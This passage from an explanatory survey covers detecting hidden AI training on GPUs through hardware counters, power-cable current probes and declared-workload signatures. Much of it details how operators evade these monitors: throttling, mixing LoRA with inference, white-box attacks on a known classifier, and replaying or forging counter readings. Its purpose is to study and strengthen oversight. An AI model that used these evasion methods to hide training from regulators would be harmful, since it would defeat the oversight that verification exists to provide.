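Detectors of hidden cryptocurrency mining are the closest practical precedent for a training monitor on personal computers. Criminals install mining programs on other people's machines to earn money at the owners' expense. The detector has to find the mining among everything else people do with their computers.

Mining is a guessing game. The program takes a block of recent transactions, adds a trial number n, and passes both through a fixed scrambling function called a hash. It is looking for an n that satisfies:

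hash(block, n) < target

If the result is too high, the program tries another number. It may do this millions of times a second, and every attempt uses the same sequence of operations.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues looked for this repetition in the main processors of two laptops. A processor can count events such as failed attempts to find data in its fast local memory. The researchers recorded counts of 28 kinds of event ten times a second, for 30 seconds at a time. They compared mining for 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary tasks, including a computer game, 3D rendering, video calls, a molecular simulation and a small machine-learning program. They made 50 recordings of each currency and task, or 1,100 per laptop.

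A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100 per cent accuracy on one laptop and 99.9 per cent on the other. A second type of classifier scored 99.9 and 99.0 per cent. Five seconds of recording worked nearly as well as 30. The detector also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs that were not in its development data, with at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, because every Bitcoin miner has to compute the same function.

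These controlled tests were easier than monitoring a computer in normal use. The researchers recorded each program separately, after it had settled into its main work. Recordings of the same 11 ordinary tasks appeared in both development and testing, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would classify an unfamiliar game or video editor. The number of recordings also limits how precisely the tests can measure the false-positive rate. If 550 independent recordings of ordinary work produced no false alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.5 per cent.

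A signature from one processor model did not work on another. Gangwal and colleagues argue that someone could collect signatures for every model, because manufacturers release only a limited number. The same presumably applies to gaming GPUs, at least for this kind of detector.

Miners can also evade a detector that watches only the main processor by moving the mining to the GPU. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes experiments by Pott and colleagues in which processor counters detected mining on the main processor with 96 per cent accuracy but were not enough to detect it on the GPU. They therefore collected readings from the GPU, including power, temperature and fan speed.

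MagTracer, a 2023 detector by Xiao and colleagues, uses a magnetic sensor instead. A mining GPU can draw up to 30 amperes, which produces a magnetic field of around 100 microteslas close to the card, roughly twice the Earth's. Slower mining would usually draw less current and so weaken the field. Other programs, including neural networks, could produce a similar field, because the signal comes from calculations that work the GPU hard and depend heavily on its memory. Field strength alone would therefore be unlikely to distinguish mining from AI work, or training from inference.

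Training is harder to detect than mining. A miner cannot change the hash function, because the rest of the network would reject its answers. The functions are also public and few, so a defender can record the signature of a new one before the currency is worth mining. The operator of a training run, by contrast, chooses the neural network, the optimiser, the number format and the number of examples in each batch, and changing the batch size alone can noticeably alter power draw. Training also shares its forward pass, usually about a third of its arithmetic, with inference, which the rules would permit. A detector that learns to recognise permitted work instead has a further problem, because that work has no fixed limits.

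Miners and AI developers also have different incentives. Gangwal and colleagues assume that miners want the highest possible profit and will not give up speed to avoid detection. This may not hold even for miners, since *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that they can slow down or run other tasks at the same time to distort the readings. Slower mining earns less money per hour, whereas a developer who trains a model more slowly still gets the finished model and may accept the delay to keep the training secret.

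## Experiments with a GPU's own counters

In a June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a detector can recognise training even when the operator accepts a slower run to hide it. Once a second, the detector read the nine counters that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves. It was a random forest, the type of classifier that had also done best on the MIT logs and against hidden mining. They published the code for their workloads, so others can repeat the runs. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty and so has an interest in showing that detection works.

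The experiments used nine GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes. Three were consumer models: the RTX 4050, an RTX 5080 in a desktop computer, and an RTX 5090 rented from a cloud company. The other six were data-centre chips, in machines with up to eight GPUs. The 1,404 runs break down as follows.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
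|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image and language models with up to 70 billion weights, including 42 LoRA runs |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 kinds of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs with language models; the rest with images, speech and other data |
| Other work | 185 | 65 scientific runs, 36 of mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 with the GPU idle, 14 others |

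The average run took about five minutes of GPU time, whereas a training run large enough to interest a regulator lasts for days or weeks. The most obvious omission for personal computers is games. Rendering programs such as Blender also draw scenes, but they don't have to respond to a player dozens of times a second. The study therefore doesn't show how often the detector would mistake a game for training.

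### From readings to a verdict

The classifier works on a window of recording, usually 30 seconds long. A 30-second window contains 270 numbers, 30 from each counter, which the program condenses into 166 features. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average, highest value and spread of each counter's readings. Another 15 measure repetition, and the remaining 34 measure things like how fast memory use grows and how often the GPU falls idle.

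An invented example shows why the features go beyond averages. One GPU is training, and draws 400 watts for five seconds, then 200 watts for five seconds, over and over. Another GPU is running inference and draws a nearly constant 300 watts. Both average 300 watts, but they differ in their coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

This is 100 ÷ 300, or 0.33, for the training GPU and close to zero for the inference GPU. Autocorrelation measures repetition by comparing each reading with the one a fixed number of seconds later. For the training GPU, it is +1 at a gap of ten seconds, because the two readings always match, and −1 at five seconds, because one is always high and the other low. If the inference GPU's small fluctuations are random, its autocorrelation is near zero at both gaps.

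Real training is rarely so neat, and much of it is too fast for this method. One reading a second can only detect cycles longer than two seconds. The one-second training step that Patel and colleagues measured at Microsoft would show up as scattered readings or as a false, slower cycle.

Each decision tree in the forest sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests. It might check whether the coefficient of variation exceeds 0.2, then whether memory use rose during the window. The tests place the window in a group with similar windows from the development data. If 80 per cent of those windows came from training, the tree's estimate is 0.8. The forest's 400 trees differ because each learns from a random sample of windows and chooses each test from a random handful of features. The classifier averages their estimates and flags the window if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

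Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether a much simpler test would be enough, one that looks only at how much arithmetic the GPU does for each byte it moves to or from memory. This ratio tends to be high in training. They measured it for 286 inference set-ups on one H100 model, and 101 of them (35 per cent) fell within the range for training. Prefill could match training almost exactly, but decode had a low ratio because it accesses memory repeatedly.

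For practical use, they therefore split the classification into two steps. One forest uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. If the work is AI, a second forest distinguishes training from inference by the pattern over time, without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Those levels depend heavily on which GPU is in the machine, and an operator can adjust them.

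### New runs, new programs and new GPUs

The headline accuracy of 98.2 per cent, with a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, is for all nine GPU models together. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group in turn, after developing it on the other four. They kept all the windows from each run in the same group, which avoids the weakness suspected in the MIT scores.

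But they ran each program about nine times on average, so the classifier had usually been trained on other runs of the program it was classifying. In a separate test on undisguised work, they held out every run of one program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. The small difference suggests that the classifier had learned something about training in general as well as patterns specific to particular programs.

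The false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent is harder to interpret because it seems to conflict with another result. Rahman and Tajdari report 100 per cent accuracy on undisguised work, for new runs on any of the nine GPUs. Only training runs were disguised, so every false positive is an error on undisguised work, and a classifier that made no such errors would have a false-positive rate of zero. The two figures presumably come from differently built classifiers. If including disguised training among the examples made one classifier more likely to mistake other work for training, then part of the 3.06 per cent is a side effect of detecting disguises. Those extra false positives could be numerous if a regulator applied the detector to millions of devices.

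The length of the window made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15 per cent with five-second windows and between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes.

A verifier will also encounter GPU models that did not exist when it built its detector. To simulate this, Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly developed the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the remaining one. It scored 100 per cent on eight of the nine models and 99.80 per cent on the B200. These scores are higher than the pooled 98.2 per cent, probably because this test covered only undisguised work. Many of the programs had also been run on the other GPUs, so mainly the hardware was new.

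Results were much worse when the classifier had learned from a single GPU model, though accuracy stayed above 90 per cent from one data-centre model to another. A classifier developed on one consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, worse than chance, probably because it had learned absolute levels that don't carry over. For example, a 5-gigabyte job is heavy for a laptop GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, while almost any language model takes more than that on a B200.

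Rahman and Tajdari consider this weakness irrelevant to governance, since a regulator could collect data from many GPUs before building a detector. That is a fair answer for data centres. For personal computers, the reverse transfer, from data-centre chips to consumer cards, matters more, and it too was weaker when the classifier had learned from only one GPU model. The classifier scored perfectly on each of the three consumer cards, but each time it had learned from the other two, so these scores don't show whether training on data-centre chips alone would be enough. To monitor home computers, a regulator would probably need recordings from a range of gaming GPUs, and of the programs people run on them.

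### Five rounds of disguise

The main part of the study had five rounds. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, then rebuilt the classifier with the disguised runs among its examples. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. In more informative tests, the researchers left each kind of disguise out of the development data in turn.

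The ranges below cover the different disguises in each round.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detection by a classifier that knew no disguises | Detection by a classifier that knew other disguises |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises, or spacing out the work | 19–100% | 98–100% |
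| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the training across GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on data from honest operators was easy to fool, and it never detected one of the disguises in the second round. After training on other disguises, it detected that one 80 per cent of the time, even though that disguise was not in its training data.

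After the third round of the contest, Rahman and Tajdari also gave the classifier two new features: the correlation between power and memory use, and the total energy consumed. They expect energy to become more important over time, because an operator can't avoid the extra arithmetic of the backward pass. But over a window of fixed length, total energy is just average power multiplied by time, so it can't replace the missing token count and model size.

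Averaged over the 18 kinds of disguise in the first four rounds, the detection rate for an unfamiliar disguise was 95.2 per cent. Including the two kinds from the fifth round lowers it to 92.2 per cent. (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives this last average as 98.2 per cent, which is the accuracy over the whole collection of runs.)

These averages give every kind of disguise the same weight, as though the operator picked one at random. An operator who tried several and kept the best would be caught less often. Of the 18 kinds, 15 had average detection rates above 93 per cent, but the other three had rates of 59, 80 and 87 per cent. The samples are also small, averaging about 21 runs per kind of disguise, so the percentages could change noticeably if the experiments were repeated.

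The results by round also leave out the false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many more honest jobs the classifier flagged as it became better at catching disguises.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the remaining disguises would be too expensive for anyone training a leading model, but they did not measure how much each one slows training. The slowdown is easy to calculate for one class of disguise, in which the operator leaves the GPU idle part of the time. At the highest level they tested, 95 per cent idle, a run would take 20 times as long. The classifier still detected this class 97.6 per cent of the time on average, although it had not been trained on it. The study gives no comparable slowdown figure for the disguises that worked best, which is where a regulator would most need one.

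### When the operator knows the detector

In the fifth round, the person designing the disguise could examine the fourth-round classifier for gaps, which security researchers call a white-box attack. The best of these disguises escaped detection 94 per cent of the time.

Rahman and Tajdari then rebuilt the classifier with some white-box disguises among its examples and tested it on others. It detected 87.4 per cent of cases in which the operator was training all the model's weights. When the operator mixed LoRA with inference, detection fell to 42.6 per cent, the lowest figure in the study. LoRA's small updates leave a weaker trace, and mixing in inference weakens it further.

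Rahman and Tajdari call this situation a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. It seems more likely than that comparison suggests. A government that might have to shut down a data centre because of a classifier's result would want to know how the classifier works, so a treaty between rival states might well require both sides to have a copy. Rahman and Tajdari have released their own classifier and invited others to attack it. On personal computers, the monitoring software would presumably run on machines owned by the people it monitors, and some of them would reverse-engineer it. The white-box results may therefore reflect normal conditions better than the 95.2 per cent average does.

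It is also unclear whether defenders can catch up. The classifier had improved after one round of white-box disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari say further rounds are needed to show whether an operator with white-box knowledge can always find another gap, and how much doing so would slow the computation.

### Several GPUs in one machine

Disguises worked least well when the training ran on several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari tried four kinds on machines with up to eight data-centre chips, and the classifier detected 99.6 to 100 per cent of cases of each kind, even when that kind was missing from its development data. When the development data contained no disguises at all, it still detected at least 72 per cent.

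They attribute this to the traffic that training creates between GPUs, which they say the classifier learned to recognise on the fast links known as NVLink. This can only be partly right, because none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic. The classifier must have detected the exchange of gradients indirectly, perhaps from changes in power or activity while the GPUs waited for one another. Another Nvidia monitoring tool has a counter for NVLink traffic, and adding it might improve detection further.

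The result is encouraging for monitoring data centres, where any large training run needs many GPUs, but it has not yet been repeated at close to that scale. All the experiments took place within single machines, while a large run connects thousands of machines over a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain distinctive there because the chips must communicate so much.

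The experiments also left out some kinds of data-centre work. They did not include a model answering many users at once, which is the main job of a commercial inference server, or programs that process large collections of data. The categories of training did not include reinforcement learning, which has long stretches of inference. All the disguises used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and an operator able to write lower-level GPU programs might find others. Every chip was from Nvidia, so the results don't cover chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

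Most personal computers have a single GPU, so the relevant figure for them is the average over the 14 single-GPU disguises from the first four rounds. That average was 93.8 per cent, and the lowest result was 59 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari describe single-GPU training as much less important than training on several GPUs. They are right at today's regulatory thresholds, but a rule for home computers would apply to single-GPU training.

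### Faster readings and closer inspection

Two other studies read the chip in different ways. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, used faster readings of a single GPU's power draw and addressed the narrower question of whether a recording resembles language-model training. Its detector learned only from recordings of training runs for Meta's Llama language models, then measured how far each new recording was from those examples. This is called one-class detection because the detector learns from only one kind of work.

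Training runs with Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, were close to the Llama examples. Inference was further away, as was training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Training runs with BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary. The detector had thus learned the pattern of one way of training language models and would probably miss other kinds of training.

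This approach has an advantage over Rahman and Tajdari's because it doesn't require examples of every game, simulation and video program. However, disguising training would make its recording look less like ordinary training, and a one-class detector classifies anything unfamiliar as something other than training. The approach therefore seems better suited to checking an operator's claim that a GPU is training a language model than to finding training that the operator wants to hide. The experiments compared only neural networks, so they don't show how closely a game or simulation would resemble the Llama examples.

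A monitor can also examine the calculations much more closely. sept-usc's *Wave*, a tool released on GitHub, does this with Nsight Compute, Nvidia's program for finding out why GPU code runs slowly. Nsight Compute can measure how much arithmetic each small part of a program does and how many bytes it loads. In a language model, these quantities depend on the number and width of the layers, so *Wave* uses them to check whether a model is the size the operator claims.

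According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* reads 24 of a GPU's detailed counters and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. Those scores aren't comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own, because *Wave* distinguishes between models that are all running inference. *Wave* reports tests on two gaming GPUs, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5080, and on the H100. One set of tests compared a model's real size with claims that were 25 per cent too low or too high. A customer might use such a check to make sure that a cloud company isn't secretly answering with a cheaper model.

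Knowing the model's size would still help detect training, because a verifier who also had the token count could rule out inference with a larger model. sept-usc tested the tool only on inference, so someone would first have to show that it works on a training run.

The larger obstacle is that *Wave* slows the job down. Rahman and Tajdari report that it adds between 1,200 and 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No operator could work under continuous monitoring of this kind. A verifier might use it for short spot checks, but the sudden slowdown would alert the operator to the check. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, by comparison, cause no measurable delay.

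### Whether the readings are genuine

On an honest machine, the power counter is fairly accurate. Rahman and Tajdari connected the desktop with the RTX 5080 to a smart plug that measured the whole computer's power, and compared the two sets of readings over 49 runs. For undisguised work the relation was approximately:

power at the wall = 0.97 × power reported by the GPU + 76 watts

The typical error was 38 watts. The plug also captured the power used by the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters could not. This was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguises, because they made the main processor work hard. A wall meter could give a verifier an extra clue in such cases, although a home computer's processor also works hard for innocent reasons, such as running many games.

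Classifying workloads from a GPU's counters fails if the operator falsifies the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could play back an old recording of permitted work while training a model. No improvement to the classifier could reveal this, because the recording would be of real permitted work. This is the main argument for external probes, which the verifier can own.

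To make the counters trustworthy, Rahman and Tajdari name three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- **A protected way to read the counters.** The monitoring program must get its values from a part of the GPU that the operator's software cannot alter.
- **An authenticated channel to the verifier.** The GPU must sign its readings with a secret key built into the hardware. It must also include a fresh random number from the verifier in each signed message, so that the operator cannot send old readings again.
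- **Secure start-up of the monitoring software.** The machine must prove that it is running the approved classifier. Otherwise the operator could substitute one that labels everything as inference.

Current GPUs don't meet these conditions. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its own activity. Nvidia offers a confidential mode to protect a customer's code and data on the chip, but it isn't intended to withstand advanced physical attacks, and researchers have already broken it at low cost. The same paper lists several successful attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, where the monitor might otherwise have run safely.

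Without new protections in gaming cards, a detector based on counters would presumably work on home computers only if their owners left it alone.

A cloud company can keep customers away from the readings by taking them from outside the rented machine, but it may get fewer readings that way. Patel and colleagues reported a limit of one reading every five seconds for Microsoft. At that rate, a 30-second window would contain six readings per counter instead of 30. Rahman and Tajdari leave such slower sampling to future work.

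## Experiments with a current probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid falsified counter readings by measuring the GPU's electricity supply with its own sensor. At least one researcher built a classifier based on counters and then changed methods for this reason. According to Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the new project's funding page, an operator could insert false readings through flaws in Nvidia's software libraries or through the operating system running alongside the job.

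A separate sensor can also take readings much more often than the one built into a GPU. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper about an open-source power meter, reports that the sensor in Nvidia GPUs produces a new value only about ten times a second, and that the software has often returned averages. The built-in sensor's accuracy has also varied. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an earlier comparison in which the GPU's energy readings were off by as much as 73 per cent of the external meter's figure, a much larger error than Rahman and Tajdari found on their desktop computer.

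### How the probe works

The probe in these experiments is a Rogowski coil, a thin copper wire wound evenly around a flexible, non-magnetic core. It loops around the power cable without touching the conductor inside. *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers* explains that a changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the coil.

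coil voltage = M × rate of change of the current

M is a constant that depends on the coil and its position. The voltage is zero while the current stays at 40 amperes, but if the current falls to 30 amperes in a thousandth of a second, the coil produces a short pulse. A circuit called an integrator adds up these pulses to reconstruct how the current changed, but it can't recover the steady level. *Current Sensor Integration Issues with Wide-Bandgap Power Converters* calls this perhaps the greatest disadvantage of such sensors.

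A GPU drawing a steady 300 watts and one drawing a steady 600 watts could therefore look much the same to the probe. It can't measure total energy, so a verifier with only this probe can't use the argument that training takes three times the energy of inference. The probe also responds weakly to fluctuations slower than 34 cycles a second, so a training step that repeats once a second shows up only indirectly, as a rise and fall in the strength of the faster fluctuations.

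A probe on the cable can miss part of a graphics card's power, because the card also draws some through the slot that connects it to the computer. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, notes this gap in a similar set-up and assumes that the operator can't touch the probe. A person with access to the machine might move or damage the probe, so a verifier would have to protect it physically.

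### Training and inference on one H200

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes the main experiment with such a probe. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp published the paper in September 2026 and revised it in November. They used a single H200, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and took about 10 million readings a second, so each five-second recording contained nearly 49 million.

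Gargiulo and Kulp used 17 publicly downloadable language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights. They ran four jobs with each model: inference, full fine-tuning (further training of all the weights), LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several small batches before each weight update. They also ran 25 jobs unrelated to AI. They recorded each of the 93 jobs ten times, making 930 recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI work.

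Each model ran full fine-tuning, LoRA and inference with the same batch size and sequences of 512 tokens. The classifier therefore could not rely on inference jobs using smaller models or less data. This is a stricter test than comparing a large training run with a lightly used chatbot.

The researchers reduced each recording to 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal is distributed across frequencies, from slow fluctuations to very fast ones. The other eight describe its pattern over time, such as how regularly it repeats and how much of the window is quiet. None depends on the absolute size of the current. As in Rahman and Tajdari's study, one random forest separates AI from non-AI work, and a second then separates training from inference.

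On models that were absent from the development data, the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time and its macro-F1 was 0.955. F1 combines precision and the detection rate in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is about 0.62 in the invented example near the start, where precision was 51 per cent and the detection rate 80 per cent. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work. A classifier that labelled every recording "training" would be correct for about 55 per cent of these recordings, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.24, because it would score zero on the other two classes.

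At 97 per cent accuracy, the classifier is wrong about 32 times in 930. The two scores are consistent with nearly all of these errors confusing training with inference and hardly any involving non-AI work. Both scores also count training that the classifier missed, so neither is a false-positive rate.

### The trace of the weight update

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update. During the update, the current fluctuates less than in the forward and backward passes, and a larger share of that fluctuation is slow. This appears as a brief dip in the recording.

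This is probably because the GPU spends most of the update waiting for its memory. In the forward pass, a batch of eight 512-token sequences uses each weight for 4,096 tokens, so the GPU does thousands of operations with every weight it loads. In the update, it does only a few operations for each weight but must read and write several numbers. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that training needs, gives this traffic as 16 bytes per weight in a standard setup with 16-bit numbers. The gradient, the optimiser's two running averages and the weight take two bytes each, and the GPU reads and writes each once.

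For a model with 8 billion weights, this comes to 128 gigabytes. At the H200's peak memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second, the transfer takes about 27 milliseconds. *FORGE* found that one common version of the optimiser reached only 24 per cent of its hardware's peak, at which the update would take about 110 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes for the same batch take about half a second at 400 trillion operations a second. The update is a small part of the step, and too short for a sensor that takes ten readings a second to record in detail.

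Memory traffic explains the dip less well for LoRA. If LoRA trains 0.4 per cent of an 8-billion-weight model, moving the numbers needed for the update should take a fraction of a millisecond. Yet in some LoRA recordings, the update took about 50 milliseconds, or 1 per cent of the five-second window. The GPU presumably spends most of that time waiting for the program to issue many small instructions. If so, the dip depends partly on the software, which the operator chooses and which developers keep trying to make faster for ordinary commercial reasons.

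In inference and in each phase of training, less than 1.5 per cent of the signal was above 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 cycles a second. This suggested that a slower sensor might be enough, so Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the classification with the sampling rate cut by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second. Accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Accuracy was lower, at 92.1 per cent, with twice as many readings a second, so chance probably accounts for part of these small differences.

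A sensor taking 38,000 readings a second still captures fluctuations of up to about 19,000 cycles a second. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper equipment than the researchers did and store far less data. A slower probe might also reveal fewer trade secrets about a company's model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites DeepTheft, a method for stealing a neural network's design using power readings. But 38,000 readings a second is nearly 4,000 times the rate of the GPU's built-in sensor, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary power meter would work.

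### Four classes of disguise

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to make training look like inference. They tested four classes of disguise on all 17 models, with ten recordings for each combination, or 680 in total. They also hardened the classifier by adding disguised training to its development data. The detection rates for the first three disguises below come from classifiers developed on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

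| Class of disguise | Detection after hardening | Loss of training speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Breaking up the weight update | At least 99% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | At least 99% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | At least 99% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was also the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's counters. It is hard to detect here because the classifier calculates its features over the whole five-second window. An update that takes up 1 per cent of the window barely changes them, even if it is easy to see in the right 50 milliseconds.

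Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a separate test that looks for the dip. It measures how strongly the current fluctuates from moment to moment, finds the quietest 20 milliseconds, and compares them with the recording as a whole:

dip depth = 1 − (quietest 20-millisecond average ÷ median of the whole recording)

If the median is 10 units and the quietest stretch averages 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of the diluted LoRA recordings. The test changes a verdict from inference to training if the depth exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the classifier. The signal also drops when a GPU is idle, but most of what remains is then high-frequency noise, so the test also requires more than half of the signal during the dip to be below 10,000 cycles a second.

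With this addition, detection of diluted LoRA rose to at least 98 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the 99 per cent for the other three disguises, because the researchers designed the test after seeing how diluted LoRA had evaded detection, and applied it only to recordings of that disguise. Nobody then tried to defeat the test. Gargiulo and Kulp say that their four disguises do not comprehensively test what a dishonest operator could do.

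The dip test also adds some false alarms. The researchers set its threshold so that it added none on the ordinary recordings they used for tuning, but on ordinary recordings they had kept aside, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The increase was largest for the classifier that had to catch an unfamiliar disguise. If the verifier treated each of the 720 five-second windows in an hour separately, an extra 2.5 points would mean about 18 more false flags an hour on a GPU doing permitted work.

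### What the disguises cost

Unlike Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much each of their disguises slowed training. For four of the 17 models, they compared the training speed under each disguise, in tokens per second, with the speed of ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model.

| Model | Breaking up the update | Throttling | Dilution | Diluted LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
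| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 39% | 56% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B | 34% | 39% | 55% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28% | 42% | 48% | 34% |

A training run that normally takes 90 days would take about 125 days at the smallest loss, 28 per cent, and more than 290 days at the largest, 69 per cent. Even the smallest loss would require 39 per cent more computing, about twice the increase that Scher and Thiergart thought a government would readily accept to hide its training.

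The overhead tended to be lower for the larger models, at least with two of the disguises. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-OSS 20B, unlike the others, uses only some of its weights for each token. But if the pattern held for the much larger models that regulators worry about, the overhead would deter operators less than we would expect from the averages.

The percentages for diluted LoRA understate the loss compared with ordinary LoRA, which is usually much faster than full fine-tuning. But the measurements count all the added inference as waste. An operator with customers would have to run some of it anyway, so the disguise would cause a smaller loss. None of these figures measures whether the resulting model is as good as one trained openly, which would matter most for LoRA because it changes so few weights.

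### Limits of the recordings

The inference recordings contain only prefill. This made the test hard in one respect, because prefill is almost the same computation as the forward pass of training. But the recordings omit decode, the phase in which a chatbot spends much of its time.

Decode, like the optimiser update, is limited by memory, so a GPU that switches between prefill and decode could also produce quiet stretches, and the dip test might mistake some of them for weight updates. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded prefill but not decode, so their false-alarm figures don't show whether this happens and don't apply directly to a working chatbot. Prefill can cause false alarms too. When Kimpson rebuilt the hardened classifier from their data and tried it on new recordings, it labelled all the prefill as training.

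The 25 non-AI jobs are simpler than most real programs. One was an idle GPU, and nearly all the others repeated a single operation, such as multiplying matrices, sorting numbers, copying memory or generating random numbers. Scientific simulations and games combine many such operations in every time step or frame. The high accuracy shows that the classifier can separate training from these simple jobs, but it is weak evidence that it can separate training from complete programs, especially any with their own regular pauses for memory.

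All the jobs also ran in an unbroken loop, whereas real training pauses from time to time, for example to save a copy of the model. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a paper on a dataset of GPU power recordings, reports that power drops almost to the level of an idle GPU during these pauses. In the probe experiments, the researchers also adjusted some gradient-accumulation jobs so that a complete cycle, including the update, would fit into five seconds. Updates can be much further apart in practice. In the reinforcement learning run from *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, a five-second recording would usually miss them. A verifier who monitored continuously could wait for an update, but would then have many more windows in which to raise a false alarm.

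Finally, every recording came from one GPU. The tests on unfamiliar models show that the classifier can recognize training in networks it had not seen, but they do not measure how it would perform on another H200 or another type of chip. Rahman and Tajdari's classifiers lost accuracy when trained on data from a single GPU model. Ignoring the absolute size of the current may reduce that problem, though the timing of the forward pass, backward pass and update would still change with the speed of the processor and its memory. The experiment also could not include the exchange of gradients between chips, which helped Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detect training on several GPUs.

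The single-GPU design is a closer match for personal computers. A probe could presumably fit around the power cable of a gaming card in a desktop, but someone would have to open the computer to install it. A laptop's GPU usually sits on the main circuit board and has no separate power cable. The verifier would also need recordings from gaming GPUs running actual games, and a way to stop owners from removing the probe at home.

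## Experiments that check declared work

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Gargiulo and Kulp's current-probe classifier both have to recognise training in every form it might take, including disguises that nobody has thought of yet. A verifier can avoid this by having the operator declare in advance which jobs the GPU will run, recording those permitted jobs, and flagging anything that looks different.

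### Two ways to classify a workload

Scher and Thiergart described both approaches for the case of one government monitoring another. In the default approach, the verifying government runs many kinds of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, builds a classifier from the readings, and applies it to the other government's data centre. They doubt this would be reliable. The other government may use different networks, different software or even chips of its own design, so its readings may not resemble the verifier's examples. It can also run any code to distort the readings, and may accept slower training to do so.

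In the alternative approach, the operator runs its usual permitted jobs on its own machines while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms that nothing else is running. The inspector records the power draw or other readings for each job as its signature, and then doesn't need to see the code again as long as later readings stay close to one of the signatures. If the readings don't fit any signature, the inspector looks at the code again and may find a violation, or only a new kind of work that needs its own signature.

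Dishonest operators would find it much harder to hide training from a signature check than from an ordinary classifier. The hidden training would have to look like one particular job on one particular set of chips, not just like something other than training. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach High, with a development time of under two years, and rate power draw alone Medium.

This requires the operator to let inspectors see its code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with little contact with their home country, until the secrets they have seen are out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. The operator could also use harmless inputs during the recording. A model answering questions about sport should load a chip in much the same way as the same model answering questions about cybersecurity, so nobody would need to see the sensitive inputs.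 In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the verifier records the signatures on its own hardware. The inspector then doesn't need access to the operator's machines, but signatures recorded on the verifier's hardware have to be valid for the operator's hardware too.

Nobody knew whether a signature for a model compressed to 8-bit numbers and running on 128 H100s would also fit that model on 16 H100s. Scher and Thiergart left this question, the most practical one, for later experiments. If every small change needs a new recording, inspectors will have to inspect the code again and again.

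### Learning from permitted work alone

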